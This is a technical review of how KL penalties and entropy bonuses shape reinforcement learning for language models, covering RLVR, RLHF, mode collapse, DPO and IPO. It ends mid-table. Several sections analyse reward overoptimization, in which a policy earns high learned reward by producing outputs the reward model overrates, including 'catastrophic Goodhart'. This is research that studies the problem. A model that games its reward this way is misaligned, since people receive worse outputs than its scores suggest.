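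| Method | MATH, 1.5 billion | Countdown, 1.5 billion | MATH, 7 billion | Countdown, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 57.0% | 64.1% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Plain bonus | 56.6% | 63.2% | 73.7% | 72.6% |
| KL-Cov | 58.2% | 66.5% | 73.8% | 73.4% |
| Trust-region entropy | 58.3% | 67.0% | 74.3% | 75.3% |

The gains are consistent but modest. Huang and colleagues haven't tested the method on answers of 128,000 tokens or more, where their own argument predicts the most trouble.

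Petrenko and colleagues' method, REPO, lowers the advantage of tokens that are more probable than average and raises that of less probable ones. A controller doubles the adjustment when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above that level. They prove that one form of REPO is equivalent to an entropy bonus, though they ran their main experiments with an approximation that requires less computation. A second method, ADAPO, moves the upper clipping limit between 1.2 and 1.32 in response to the entropy. Both outperformed the methods they modify, GRPO and DAPO.

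Some adjustments of this kind don't work as intended. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* finds that some methods that add entropy to the advantage speed up entropy collapse once entropy has started to fall.

### Keeping or dropping the KL penalty

Published recipes differ on whether to penalize divergence from the original model. GRPO and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made it popular, include the penalty. DAPO, Cui and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues omit it. Others periodically reset the reference policy or exempt some tokens from the penalty. Keeping the model close to a trusted one matters less when a program checks the answers, because the program is harder to exploit than a learned reward.

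The penalty also limits learning. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of being correct by exp(1/β). If the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the best policy solves it 96% of the time with β = 0.1 but only 2.7% of the time with β = 0.3. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) likewise found that smaller penalties led to higher scores.

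The researchers also found a reason to keep the KL penalty. Large training systems often save time by learning from answers generated by slightly outdated copies of the model. In these experiments, training became unstable without a KL penalty, and a small one (β = 0.005) stabilized it. This reason for using the penalty does not depend on whether the reward is trustworthy.

Comparisons between recipes are harder to interpret because many recipes don't apply the penalty they describe. Developers can't sum the KL divergence over all possible answers, so they estimate it from sampled ones. The plain estimate is log(π/ρ), where π is the policy being trained and ρ is the reference policy. Another estimate, log(π/ρ) + ρ/π − 1, usually varies less, and both are correct on average.

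Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that a correct estimate of the KL divergence can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each answer and how often the model gives that answer. Software that differentiates the estimate directly misses the second effect. For the plain estimate, the resulting gradient averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise. For the other estimate, the result is the gradient of KL(ρ‖π), with the two policies swapped. Shah and colleagues tested both estimates in both places.

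| Estimate | Where it enters | Average effect | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | reward | intended penalty | stable, best scores |
| Plain | differentiated directly | no penalty | often unstable |
| Lower-variance | reward | distorted penalty | partial or complete collapse |
| Lower-variance | differentiated directly | swapped penalty | stable, lower scores |

GRPO uses the combination in the last row. For a single choice, the best policy under the swapped penalty is

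π(a) = β·ρ(a) / (λ − r(a))

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This isn't exponential in the reward. Take the first section's three options, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With β = 0.1, the intended penalty leaves the worst option a probability of about two in a billion, while the swapped penalty leaves it 0.5%. An observer who applied the exponential formula to the second policy would infer that the best option beats the worst by 0.52, when the true difference is 2. For whole answers the situation is messier still, because Tang and Munos show that penalizing each token this way doesn't match the gradient of any standard divergence between complete answers.

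### Does entropy help models find new answers?

Petrenko and colleagues provide the best evidence that preserving entropy during training helps models learn. They trained a model on competition mathematics and then on tasks in simulated phone apps, and repeated the experiment in the reverse order. Models that had lost their entropy in the first stage learned much less in the second than those that had kept it. Runs with more entropy in total also tended to have higher test accuracy, while differences confined to the last few updates hardly mattered, as one would expect if entropy is useful only for exploration.

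But the methods that preserve entropy also change which tokens the model learns from, so these results don't isolate entropy as the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites several studies in which reducing entropy helped, and questions whether entropy directly affects performance. Petrenko and colleagues got their own best result on the app tasks from RLOO with more precise arithmetic and no explicit entropy control.

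The trust-region experiments suggest that where randomness is added matters more than how much is added. Huang and colleagues got better accuracy from rewarding variety among the top two tokens than among the top ten, and little or no improvement from rewarding it across the whole vocabulary. Undirected noise is a tolerable way to search in robot control because a random movement usually leads to another position from which the robot can continue, whereas a random token in a proof usually leaves no useful way to continue.

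Even among plausible tokens, entropy is a crude measure of exploration, because it counts tokens with nearly the same meaning as separate options. An entropy bonus rewards a model as much for choosing evenly between "so" and "therefore" as for choosing evenly between induction and proof by contradiction.

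## The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers learn the reward from people's judgments when a program can't check the result, such as whether a summary is fair or a reply is polite. The learned reward is wrong in places, which is largely why the KL penalty became standard in RLHF. Researchers have also credited the penalty with keeping text fluent, preserving variety and turning training into a form of Bayesian inference.

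### Two assumptions in one pipeline

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) describes the usual three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples of the task. This supervised model then generates pairs of answers, and people pick the better answer in each pair. A reward model learns scores that make those picks likely under the Bradley–Terry model. In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the language model to maximize the average score of its answers minus β times its KL divergence from the supervised model, which serves as the reference policy.

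The second stage uses the exponential formula to describe people's choices, with the choice temperature τ fixed at 1. This is an assumption about human judgment and may be false. In the third stage, the same formula describes the best policy, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β). That policy follows from the objective the developers chose, so the only uncertainty is whether training reaches it.

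β and τ are independent parameters. If people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the best policy chooses A over B 99.995% of the time.

### Why researchers added the penalty

KL control is a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying near a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They first trained a network to predict the next note of a melody, then used reinforcement learning to make its melodies follow rules of music theory. The rules don't capture everything that makes a melody pleasing, and a network that learned only from data produced wandering tunes. The researchers wanted to use both the rules and the data "without relying on either as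 a perfect metric of task success".

Entropy came in as what they call a "byproduct". The penalty splits into two parts, as Juneja and colleagues also show:

−KL(π‖ρ) = H(π) + Σ π(a) log ρ(a)

The KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a term that rewards options to which the reference policy ρ gives a high probability. Jaques and colleagues also tried a version without the entropy bonus. Its best policy is deterministic, so they had to add randomness back when generating melodies. They welcomed the entropy term because they wanted varied output.

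In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, with rewards learned from human choices. They write that the penalty "plays the role of an entropy bonus" and keeps the policy within the range where the learned reward is valid. In their style tasks it is also "an important part of the task definition", because people judged only whether a continuation was positive or vividly descriptive, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. The learned reward in those tasks therefore represents only part of what the researchers wanted.

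One of their comparisons is relevant to the second purpose. They trained some policies using labels for only the original model's outputs, and others using labels that they kept collecting as the policy changed. On a set of online posts with summaries, people preferred the summaries from the policy with fresh labels 71% of the time. Fresh labels made no difference in the style tasks. Despite the penalty, the summarizer had evidently begun producing outputs that the old reward model judged less reliably.

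Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences from the reference. In some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β to reach it, raising β by up to 2% per step when the policy was too far from the reference and lowering it when the policy was too close.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, an instruction-following model from 2022, used the same recipe, but its developers also mixed in training on ordinary pretraining text "to fix the performance regressions on public NLP datasets", as Lambert notes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. This suggests that the penalty hadn't preserved all the model's earlier abilities. Later descriptions, such as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), give the penalty's main purpose as limiting the consequences of reward errors.

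Some developers have since dropped the KL penalty. Lambert reports that the makers of GLM-5, a 2026 model, removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert's own group found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and set β to zero for its agents. Lambert connects the shift to the growing use of rewards that a program can verify.

### The reference policy as a prior

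Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) justify the penalty differently in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Without the penalty, a policy that maximizes reward puts all its probability on the single best text, even if the reward is perfect and the policy has explored everything. They argue that nobody wants a language model that can produce only one text, however good.

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. In the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and the best policy is the posterior. Training approximates this posterior because a policy's expected penalized reward falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the same proof justifies variational inference, a standard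 way to approximate posteriors.

The main practical attraction is that developers can choose a target distribution separately from the method for producing it. For example, to get a model that never swears, they could define a target that gives texts with swear words probability zero and keeps the relative odds of all others. They could then sample from it without any training, by discarding any text that contains a swear word.

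The algebra works for any reward, but the update can be interpreted as inference only if r/β equals the log probability of some observation given the response, up to an additive constant. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes the reward as specifying a log likelihood. Suppose the observation is that a randomly chosen reader approves, and readers approve of answer A 90% of the time and answer B 60% of the time. If the reward is the log of the approval rate and β = 1, the update multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, as if ten readers had approved independently. If the reward model makes the same mistake every time, the other nine approvals add no information and the posterior is overconfident.

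Rewards from Bradley–Terry comparisons fit the interpretation only when β equals τ, the temperature of the labeller's softmax choice rule. Suppose a labeller who follows this rule picks one answer from a huge number drawn from the reference policy ρ. The chance of picking a given answer is then proportional to ρ·exp(r/τ), which is the KL-penalized optimum with β = τ. Under the standard assumption that τ = 1, a model trained with β = 1 would match this labeller, including the labeller's noise. At β = 0.1 it would match a labeller ten times as consistent as the real ones. Both results depend on IIA holding for very long lists of answers, many of them near-duplicates.

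Developers tune β for good results or, like Ziegler and colleagues, adjust it to reach a target KL divergence, rather than basing it on how strong their evidence is. Someone who regarded the reward as evidence would have no reason to discount it merely because it had changed the policy a lot. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance for choosing settings like β.

"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" also cites experiments in which reinforcement learning without a divergence term makes text degenerate, and others in which some methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. These results are a good reason to think about the target distribution, but that distribution can be useful even if it isn't any agent's posterior.

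Korbak and colleagues mention a finding from an earlier study of RLHF that their account does not explain. During training, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for the optimal policy may explain this. If the rewards of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ·√(2·KL). With a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 8 corresponds to a gain of 4. This would account for the finding if policies in training pass close to the optima for successively smaller values of β.

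### Closeness or randomness

The KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, so its benefit could come from randomness or from closeness to the reference policy. Çağatan and Akgün separated the two by removing the reference policy and keeping an entropy bonus. They trained open models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize posts, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the models' summaries with existing ones.

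With the smaller model, every entropy coefficient tested led to overoptimization at a learning rate that works well with the KL penalty. The learned reward rose while the quality it was meant to measure fell. At a tenth of that learning rate, the model trained with an entropy bonus won about half of its comparisons, against 30–35% for the supervised starting model and 50–55% for good runs with a KL penalty. But a run without the bonus also won about half, so the improvement didn't come from the bonus. Entropy fell or stayed steady in this model's good runs and rose in its overoptimized ones.

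Every entropy variant of the larger model ended up worse than the model it started from, even at one twentieth of the learning rate that gave strong results with the KL penalty.

A small example shows why the two terms protect so differently. Suppose a model can give an ordinary answer, a good answer, or nonsense that the reward model overrates. In that order, the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the true qualities are 0, 1 and −1, and the reference probabilities are 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001. The table shows the best policy under each term.

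| Coefficient (β or α) | Nonsense, KL penalty | Average quality, KL penalty | Nonsense, entropy bonus | Average quality, entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.23 | 67% | −0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.45 | 87% | −0.75 |
| 0.25 | 4.5% | 0.78 | 98% | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | 96% | −0.91 | over 99.9% | −1.00 |

The entropy bonus does not distinguish the nonsense from any other answer, and no value of α makes the good answer more likely than the nonsense. The KL penalty penalizes the nonsense heavily because the reference policy almost never produces it. But this protection is sensitive to β. Quality falls from its best value in the table to its worst when β drops from 0.25 to 0.1. Çağatan and Akgün likewise found that changing only the KL coefficient turned a successful run into an overoptimized one.

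Their comparison changes the strength of the regularization as well as the reference policy, because the KL penalty is summed over all the tokens in a summary while the entropy bonus is averaged per token. The association between entropy and overoptimization could also run in either direction, since a model that has started producing nonsense may have high entropy whatever the cause. They tested the link by penalizing entropy instead. This prevented overoptimization in the smaller model at the higher learning rate, but in the larger model it either stalled learning or failed to prevent overoptimization.

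KL divergence from the original model doesn't fully determine how training turns out. The smaller and larger models ended their entropy-bonus runs at nearly the same KL divergence, but only the larger one collapsed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports an earlier finding that, at a given KL divergence, an explicit penalty increases the learned reward but not the true reward, so stopping early can work as well as a penalty. Reinforcement learning may also keep a model fairly close to the original without a penalty. Lambert describes research in which models that learned from their own outputs tended to reach solutions near the original model, which may be why the smaller model did well with no bonus and a low learning rate.

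### Why the best policy can lack variety

Juneja and colleagues say that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing the same few outputs. Their proof shows that the best policy gives some probability to every option that the reference policy allows. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show how little that can amount to. For any two responses, the best policy satisfies

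log(p(a)/p(b)) = log(ρ(a)/ρ(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

If the reference policy gives two responses equally often, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better one by exp(0.1/β). At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the better response becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The worse response keeps a positive probability, but one too small for it ever to be sampled in practice.

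If two responses have the same reward, perfect training leaves the ratio of their probabilities exactly as it was in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. For example, if the reference policy produces one correct proof a hundred times less often than another with the same reward, the trained policy will too.

When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one the trained policy makes more likely. In one simulation, two good responses had rewards of 1 and 0.75, but the log probability of the higher-reward response under the reference policy was 1.9 lower. The formula predicts equal probabilities at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. Consistent with this, the trained policy gave the lower-reward response more probability at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward response more at β = 0.10.

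They conclude that training loses diversity because it correctly solves the optimization problem. This is convincing for RLHF, since a reward model rarely gives two answers the same score and a small β amplifies any difference between scores. When correct answers earn equal rewards, though, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among them, so any loss of diversity among those answers must come from the training process. One of their experiments seems to show this. They asked a 3-billion-parameter model for a random number, 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the original model favoured. Unless the original model almost always answered 1, the formula predicts a mixture of both numbers, weighted towards 1.

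Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. In each batch of responses, it finds those that score above a threshold and chooses as an anchor the one with the highest reference probability. It then replaces the reward of every response y above the threshold with

r(anchor) + β·(log ρ(anchor) − log ρ(y))

MARA adds an amount to the reward that cancels the difference in reference probability, so all the good responses become equally likely at the optimum. Suppose two correct answers each earn a reward of 1, their reference probabilities are 0.6 and 0.06, and the KL coefficient β is 0.1. MARA raises the rarer answer's reward to 1.23, and the optimal policy then gives both answers equally often instead of ten to one.

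With MARA, many runs in the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model with a learned reward and tested it on creative questions, scoring its answers with a second reward model that hadn't been used in training.

| Training | Learned reward | Second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
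| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, ordinary KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, KL with the policies swapped | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the second reward model and 0.25 for the count of distinct answers, so only the last row shows a clear gain in variety. Every trained model scored lower than the original on a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning. In a drug-design task, MARA found more high-scoring molecules on average in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in two, but it didn't reliably produce a wider range of molecular structures.

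MARA also removes a protection against answers that exploit the reward model. In the example with the nonsense answer, both the good answer and the nonsense would pass a threshold of 1. With β = 0.25, MARA would then make them equally likely at 46% each, and average quality would fall from 0.78 to zero. A low reference probability may mean that an answer is original or that it exploits the reward model, and MARA raises the reward in both cases. The risk is small when a program verifies the answers and larger with a learned reward, although the higher scores from the second reward model suggest that exploitation wasn't a serious problem in the chat experiment.

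Other researchers change different parts of the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but doesn't remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that without a penalty the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) recommends replacing the usual KL divergence with another measure. GX-Chen and colleagues found that swapping the two policies in the KL divergence doesn't prevent collapse by itself.

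### Learning from less feedback

The KL penalty also has a statistical benefit, separate from its effects on fluency and variety. Suppose a system repeatedly collects feedback, updates its estimate of the reward and adjusts its policy. Its regret is the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best one over T rounds. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that regret can be limited to logarithmic growth in T when the objective includes a KL penalty, whereas standard guarantees without the penalty grow with the square root of T. At 10,000 rounds, the logarithm is 9.2 and the square root is 100, ignoring constant factors.

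With the KL penalty, the loss from small errors in the estimated rewards is roughly quadratic in those errors. If the estimates are off by δ(a), the resulting policy falls short of the optimum by about Var(δ)/(2β), where the variance is over the policy's own choices. Take two options worth 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy and β = 1. Overestimating the better option by 0.1 lowers the objective by about 0.001, and overestimating it by 0.01 lowers it by about a hundredth of that. Estimation errors typically shrink in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, so the loss per round shrinks in proportion to 1/t and the total loss grows logarithmically. Without the penalty, a small error can make the policy switch entirely to the wrong option, and the loss can then be as large as the error.

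This is the argument from mathematical convenience, since the saving comes from strong concavity. The regret measures the shortfall in penalized reward, so it counts against moving away from the reference policy even when people would like the result. The guarantee weakens as β shrinks. It also depends on fresh feedback to keep correcting the estimates, whereas the basic RLHF pipeline keeps the reward model fixed, so its errors remain.

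### Whether the penalty prevents overoptimization

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the error in a policy's average reward for a fixed reward model, assuming rewards between 0 and 1. The bound is the reward model's typical error on its own training data multiplied by an amplification factor. When the prompts are the same for the policy as in the training data, and the training answers came from the reference policy, the factor is √(Σ π(a)²/ρ(a)), where π(a) and ρ(a) are the probabilities of answer a under the policy and the reference policy.

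Suppose the typical error is 0.05, and training raises an answer's probability from 0.1% to 50%. The amplification factor is then about 16, and the bound on the error is 0.79, which guarantees almost nothing on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the KL divergence is only about 2.8. For an answer that the policy now gives half the time, the divergence grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the amplification factor grows with its square root. A moderate divergence is therefore compatible with a large error. Tang and colleagues add that implementations often clip the log ratio in the penalty to keep training stable. Beyond the clipping point, a response can become still more unusual without increasing the penalty.

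Kwa and colleagues study rewards with no upper limit, modeling the learned reward as true quality plus an error. Their result depends on whether the error is light-tailed, like a bell curve, or heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

If the error in the reward has a heavy tail, a policy can gain a large average reward with only a small KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose that under the reference policy the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². A policy could raise the probability of an error above 1,000 from one in a million to 1%, which adds at least about 10 to its average reward at a KL divergence of 0.08. It could get the same gain at a divergence of only 0.00015 by raising the probability of an error above a million to one in 100,000. If the error instead followed a normal distribution with standard deviation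 1, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy behaves like the original model nearly all the time, so its true quality barely changes, but its learned reward can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The exponential formula also fails because its normalizing constant is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists.

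The penalty works well if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality then rises without limit as β falls towards zero, provided that quality has no upper limit. But they note that in earlier experiments, true quality fell when the KL divergence grew too large. Real reward models must therefore violate some condition of the theorem, and Kwa and colleagues think it is probably independence. The example with the nonsense answer violates independence, because the reward model overrates the worst answer.

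They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, while the results for random strings of tokens were less clear for one of the reward models. Sampling reveals little about extremely rare texts, so they also searched directly for inputs with high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.02 in reward at a divergence of 13. These models therefore seem safe from catastrophic overoptimization, though future sources of reward may not be. Bounding the reward would rule out the catastrophic kind, but not ordinary overoptimization. In the example, the learned reward never exceeds 2, and with β = 0.1 the best policy still gives the nonsense answer 96% of the time.

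## Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines RLHF's two uses of the exponential formula so that the reward no longer appears in the calculation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) because reinforcement learning on a separate reward model takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. The developer instead trains the language model directly on the recorded comparisons, much as one would train a classifier to pick the winner.

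### The derivation

With reference policy ρ, the best policy under RLHF's KL penalty gives response y the probability

π(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a sum over every possible response, so no computer can calculate it for a language model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z

Now suppose people compare a response w, which wins, with a response l, which loses. Under the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1, the probability of this choice depends only on r(w) − r(l). The term β log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

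r(w) − r(l) = β log(π(w)/ρ(w)) − β log(π(l)/ρ(l))

The probability that people choose w over l is σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Each comparison requires only four probabilities, which language models can compute.

Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80%, and people choose A over B 73% of the time, which implies a reward difference of 1. With β = 0.5, the difference between the two log-ratios must be 2. The odds of A against B therefore rise by a factor of 7.39, from 0.25 to 1.85, and the trained policy gives A 65% of the time. RLHF would reach the same policy by fitting the reward difference of 1 and then optimizing against it.

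Training weights each comparison by how badly the current policy predicts it. All comparisons start with a weight of one half. The weight falls to 0.05 if β times the winner's log-ratio is 3 higher than β times the loser's, and rises to 0.95 if it is 3 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could produce degenerate text without this weighting.

Rafailov et al. (2023) compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on models with up to 6 billion parameters. When GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of online posts with human-written ones, DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In a task with a known reward, writing positive film reviews, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Both methods have the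 same objective, so this result suggests that DPO optimized it better.

### Why the derivation needs both exponentials

The derivation depends on both the Bradley–Terry model of people's choices and the designer's KL penalty. If annotators' errors followed a normal distribution instead, choices would still depend only on reward differences and log Z would still cancel, but the loss would have a different formula. If annotators rated single answers as good or bad, log Z would not cancel because there would be no second answer to compare. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe Kahneman–Tversky optimization, a method for such ratings that uses a different model of choice.

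Changing the penalty also changes the result. Swapping the two policies in the KL divergence makes the reward a constant minus β·ρ(y)/π(y), so the loss compares ratios instead of their logarithms. Some other penalties let the best policy give a response zero probability. We then can't solve for that response's reward, because any sufficiently low reward would lead to the same probability. With no penalty, we can learn only which response is best from the best policy.

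Rafailov and colleagues give two of the usual reasons for the penalty, reward accuracy and variety, but these would support many penalties that keep the policy near the reference. Mathematical convenience better explains this particular choice, because the derivation needs a penalty that links each policy to one set of reward differences by a simple formula. An entropy bonus also provides such a link. SimPO, a variant without a reference policy, is roughly DPO with that bonus, a combination that did poorly in Çağatan and Akgün's tests with reinforcement learning.

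### The log-ratio as a reward

The quantity β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) is called the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be written this way after adding a suitable constant for each prompt. That constant sets the implicit reward's zero point. A positive value means that training has made the response more likely than under the reference policy, which doesn't necessarily mean the response is good.

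The implicit reward can also rank two responses differently from their probabilities. Suppose training raises the probability of response A from 1% to 10% and lowers that of response B from 90% to 60%. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.23 and −0.04. A has the higher reward, but the model is still six times as likely to give B as A.

Anyone can calculate this log-ratio for any model and an earlier version of it, including a model trained to imitate a particular writer. The result is a reward in the sense of the derivation only if training reached the best policy for the KL-penalized objective at that value of β. Otherwise, it only measures how training changed the model's probabilities.

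### Two jobs for one coefficient

RLHF keeps the choice temperature τ and the KL coefficient β separate, but in DPO a single coefficient does both jobs. If the derivation leaves τ free instead of fixing it at 1, the predicted choice probability is

σ((β/τ) · [log(π(w)/ρ(w)) − log(π(l)/ρ(l))])

DPO depends on β and τ only through the ratio β/τ. If a policy has multiplied the odds of A against B by 10 relative to the reference model, DPO predicts that people choose A 56% of the time when the ratio is 0.1 and 91% of the time when it is 1. The ratio therefore sets both the strength of the penalty on the policy and how rational the annotators are assumed to be.

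If the annotators' temperature is 2 and the developer wants a KL coefficient of 0.1 on the annotators' actual rewards, the loss should use 0.05. A developer who assumes τ = 1 and enters 0.1 gets a policy whose log-ratios to the reference policy are half as large as intended, as though the KL coefficient on the actual rewards were 0.2.

Developers have to choose the coefficient on grounds other than the comparisons, because a flexible enough policy can fit the comparisons equally well at any value by rescaling its log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in the film-review task and compared the resulting rewards and KL divergences.

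### When one answer always wins

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identify a problem with nearly unanimous preferences. If A beats B in every recorded comparison, no finite reward difference fits the data perfectly. A difference of 5 predicts that A wins 99.3% of the time, and a difference of 10 fits better still. The best policy under DPO therefore never produces B, however large β is.

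The labels for a pair can be unanimous even when people disagree about it. If people prefer A 80% of the time, three independent comparisons will all favour A about half the time. Many datasets contain only one label for each pair, so every pair in them looks unanimous.

RLHF has the same problem in theory, since its reward model should also fit an infinite reward difference. In practice, developers regularize the reward model, so it underfits and its rewards stay finite. The KL penalty therefore still has an effect when the policy is trained. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. Developers can stop DPO early, but then both β and the stopping time limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

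Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), rewards a response by its probability of beating a random response from the data. This reward can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has an effect. For each comparison, IPO minimizes

(log(π(w)/ρ(w)) − log(π(l)/ρ(l)) − 1/(2β))²

The target, 1/(2β), is finite. The table shows how often the best policy gives A when the data contain only A and B and the reference policy gives each half the time.

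| β | DPO, A wins 73% | DPO, A always wins | IPO, A wins 73% | IPO, A always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 100% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 | 73% | 100% | 56% | 62% |
| 10 | 52% | 100% | 51% | 51% |

IPO has a drawback for anyone who wants to know what people value, because a response's reward depends on which other responses it is compared with. Suppose a response always beats bad responses and beats good ones half the time. Its reward is 0.5 if the data contain only good responses and 0.75 if half of them are bad, though people's opinion of it is the same. The reward also compresses strong preferences. Raising the share of people who prefer a response from 73% to 100% only about doubles the difference that IPO aims for.

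In Azar and colleagues' tests with three actions and one comparison per pair, DPO always converged to a single action, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. They also report a four-action problem in which DPO and IPO favour different actions. This is puzzling because, if all pairs are equally common, Bradley–Terry scores rank actions in the same order as their average win rates. DPO's exact solution should then favour the action with an average win rate of 69%, as IPO does, but they report that it favours one with an average win rate of 50%.

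Tests comparing IPO with DPO on language models have had mixed results. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on general preference data and tested it on difficult exam questions. It answered 31.7% correctly after IPO and 27.1% after DPO. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, trained another 8-billion-parameter model and got the opposite result on a test of conversation. After an adjustment for length, their model won 20.4% of comparisons after IPO and 25.1% after DPO.

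### Responses outside the data

DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses in each pair. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B 10% each and a third response, C, 80%, and the data contain only comparisons in which A is preferred to B. A policy that gives A, B and C 50%, 5% and 45% has the same loss as one that gives them 1%, 0.1% and 98.9%. In the second case, training has reduced the probability of the preferred response from 10% to 1%. In RLHF, the reward model would score C, possibly wrongly, and the KL penalty would include the change in C's probability.

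Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that the known guarantees for DPO require data covering the responses of every policy it might choose. Without that coverage, DPO can do worse than a policy the data cover well. They add that DPO's loss can keep improving while the model's responses get worse, and that loss on held-out comparisons is an unreliable guide to when to stop training.

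Their remedy splits the comparisons into separate sets and trains a policy on each. It then gives each response the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns it, after some adjustments, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If one policy gives a strange answer 60% of the time and two others give it 1% and 2% of the time, its probability before rescaling is 1%. They prove that, for finite sets of prompts and responses, this method needs good coverage only of the policy it is compared with. In their experiments, it improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

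### When the policy cannot express the reward

The derivation of DPO also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response combinations, so changing one response's probability changes others too. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the closest reward the policy can express, and that what counts as closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

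In their example, three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Suppose the data compare only the first and third answers. People usually prefer the first, and the policy can fit this only by raising θ, which also makes the second answer, the best of the three, less likely.

The table works this out for β = 1 and unlimited Bradley–Terry data.

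| Policy | Answer worth 2 | Answer worth 3 | Answer worth 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
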